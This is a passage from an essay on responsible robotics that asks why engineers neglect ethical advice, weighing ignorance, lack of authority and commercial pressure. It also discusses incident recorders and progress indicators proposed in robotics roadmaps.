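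Ignorance of engineering explains some of the failures. Half of the academic articles on the ethics of automated vehicles mentioned a dilemma that no company recognised as its problem. Many of Fleres's participants thought that policymakers didn't understand robots, and one accused them of relying on science fiction. But Fleres and colleagues point out that some participants also misunderstood what ethical principles are for and expected them to work like specifications. Jamie Wallace, another member of the REELER team, argues that social concerns are part of an engineer's job because design always builds some values into a machine. Ignorance better explains why engineers reject bad advice than why they neglect good advice, such as to consult the welders first.

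The remaining explanations are engineers' lack of authority and the commercial pressure on the people above them, which are hard to separate. Sorenson, Widder and Ali worked with different groups, and each found people who saw a problem but couldn't act on it. The recorder fits these explanations too. Many of the Roadmap's other proposals were also specific and fairly cheap. The main difference was that carmakers, insurers and regulators all wanted the recorder for their own purposes.

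This evidence depends largely on engineers' own accounts, and an engineer who is asked why he built a machine that made people's work worse has a motive to blame the customer. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by giving some engineering teams the power to delay a product over an ethical problem and comparing their machines with those of similar teams that received only training.

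Better records would help too. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, from the Spanish AI research institute IIIA-CSIC, lists indicators of progress among the field's urgent needs, and a system for reporting irresponsible incidents as a medium-term goal. An indicator can be simple. Counting how many robots on sale carry a recorder, and how often investigators have used one, would measure changes in design and early changes in outcomes.
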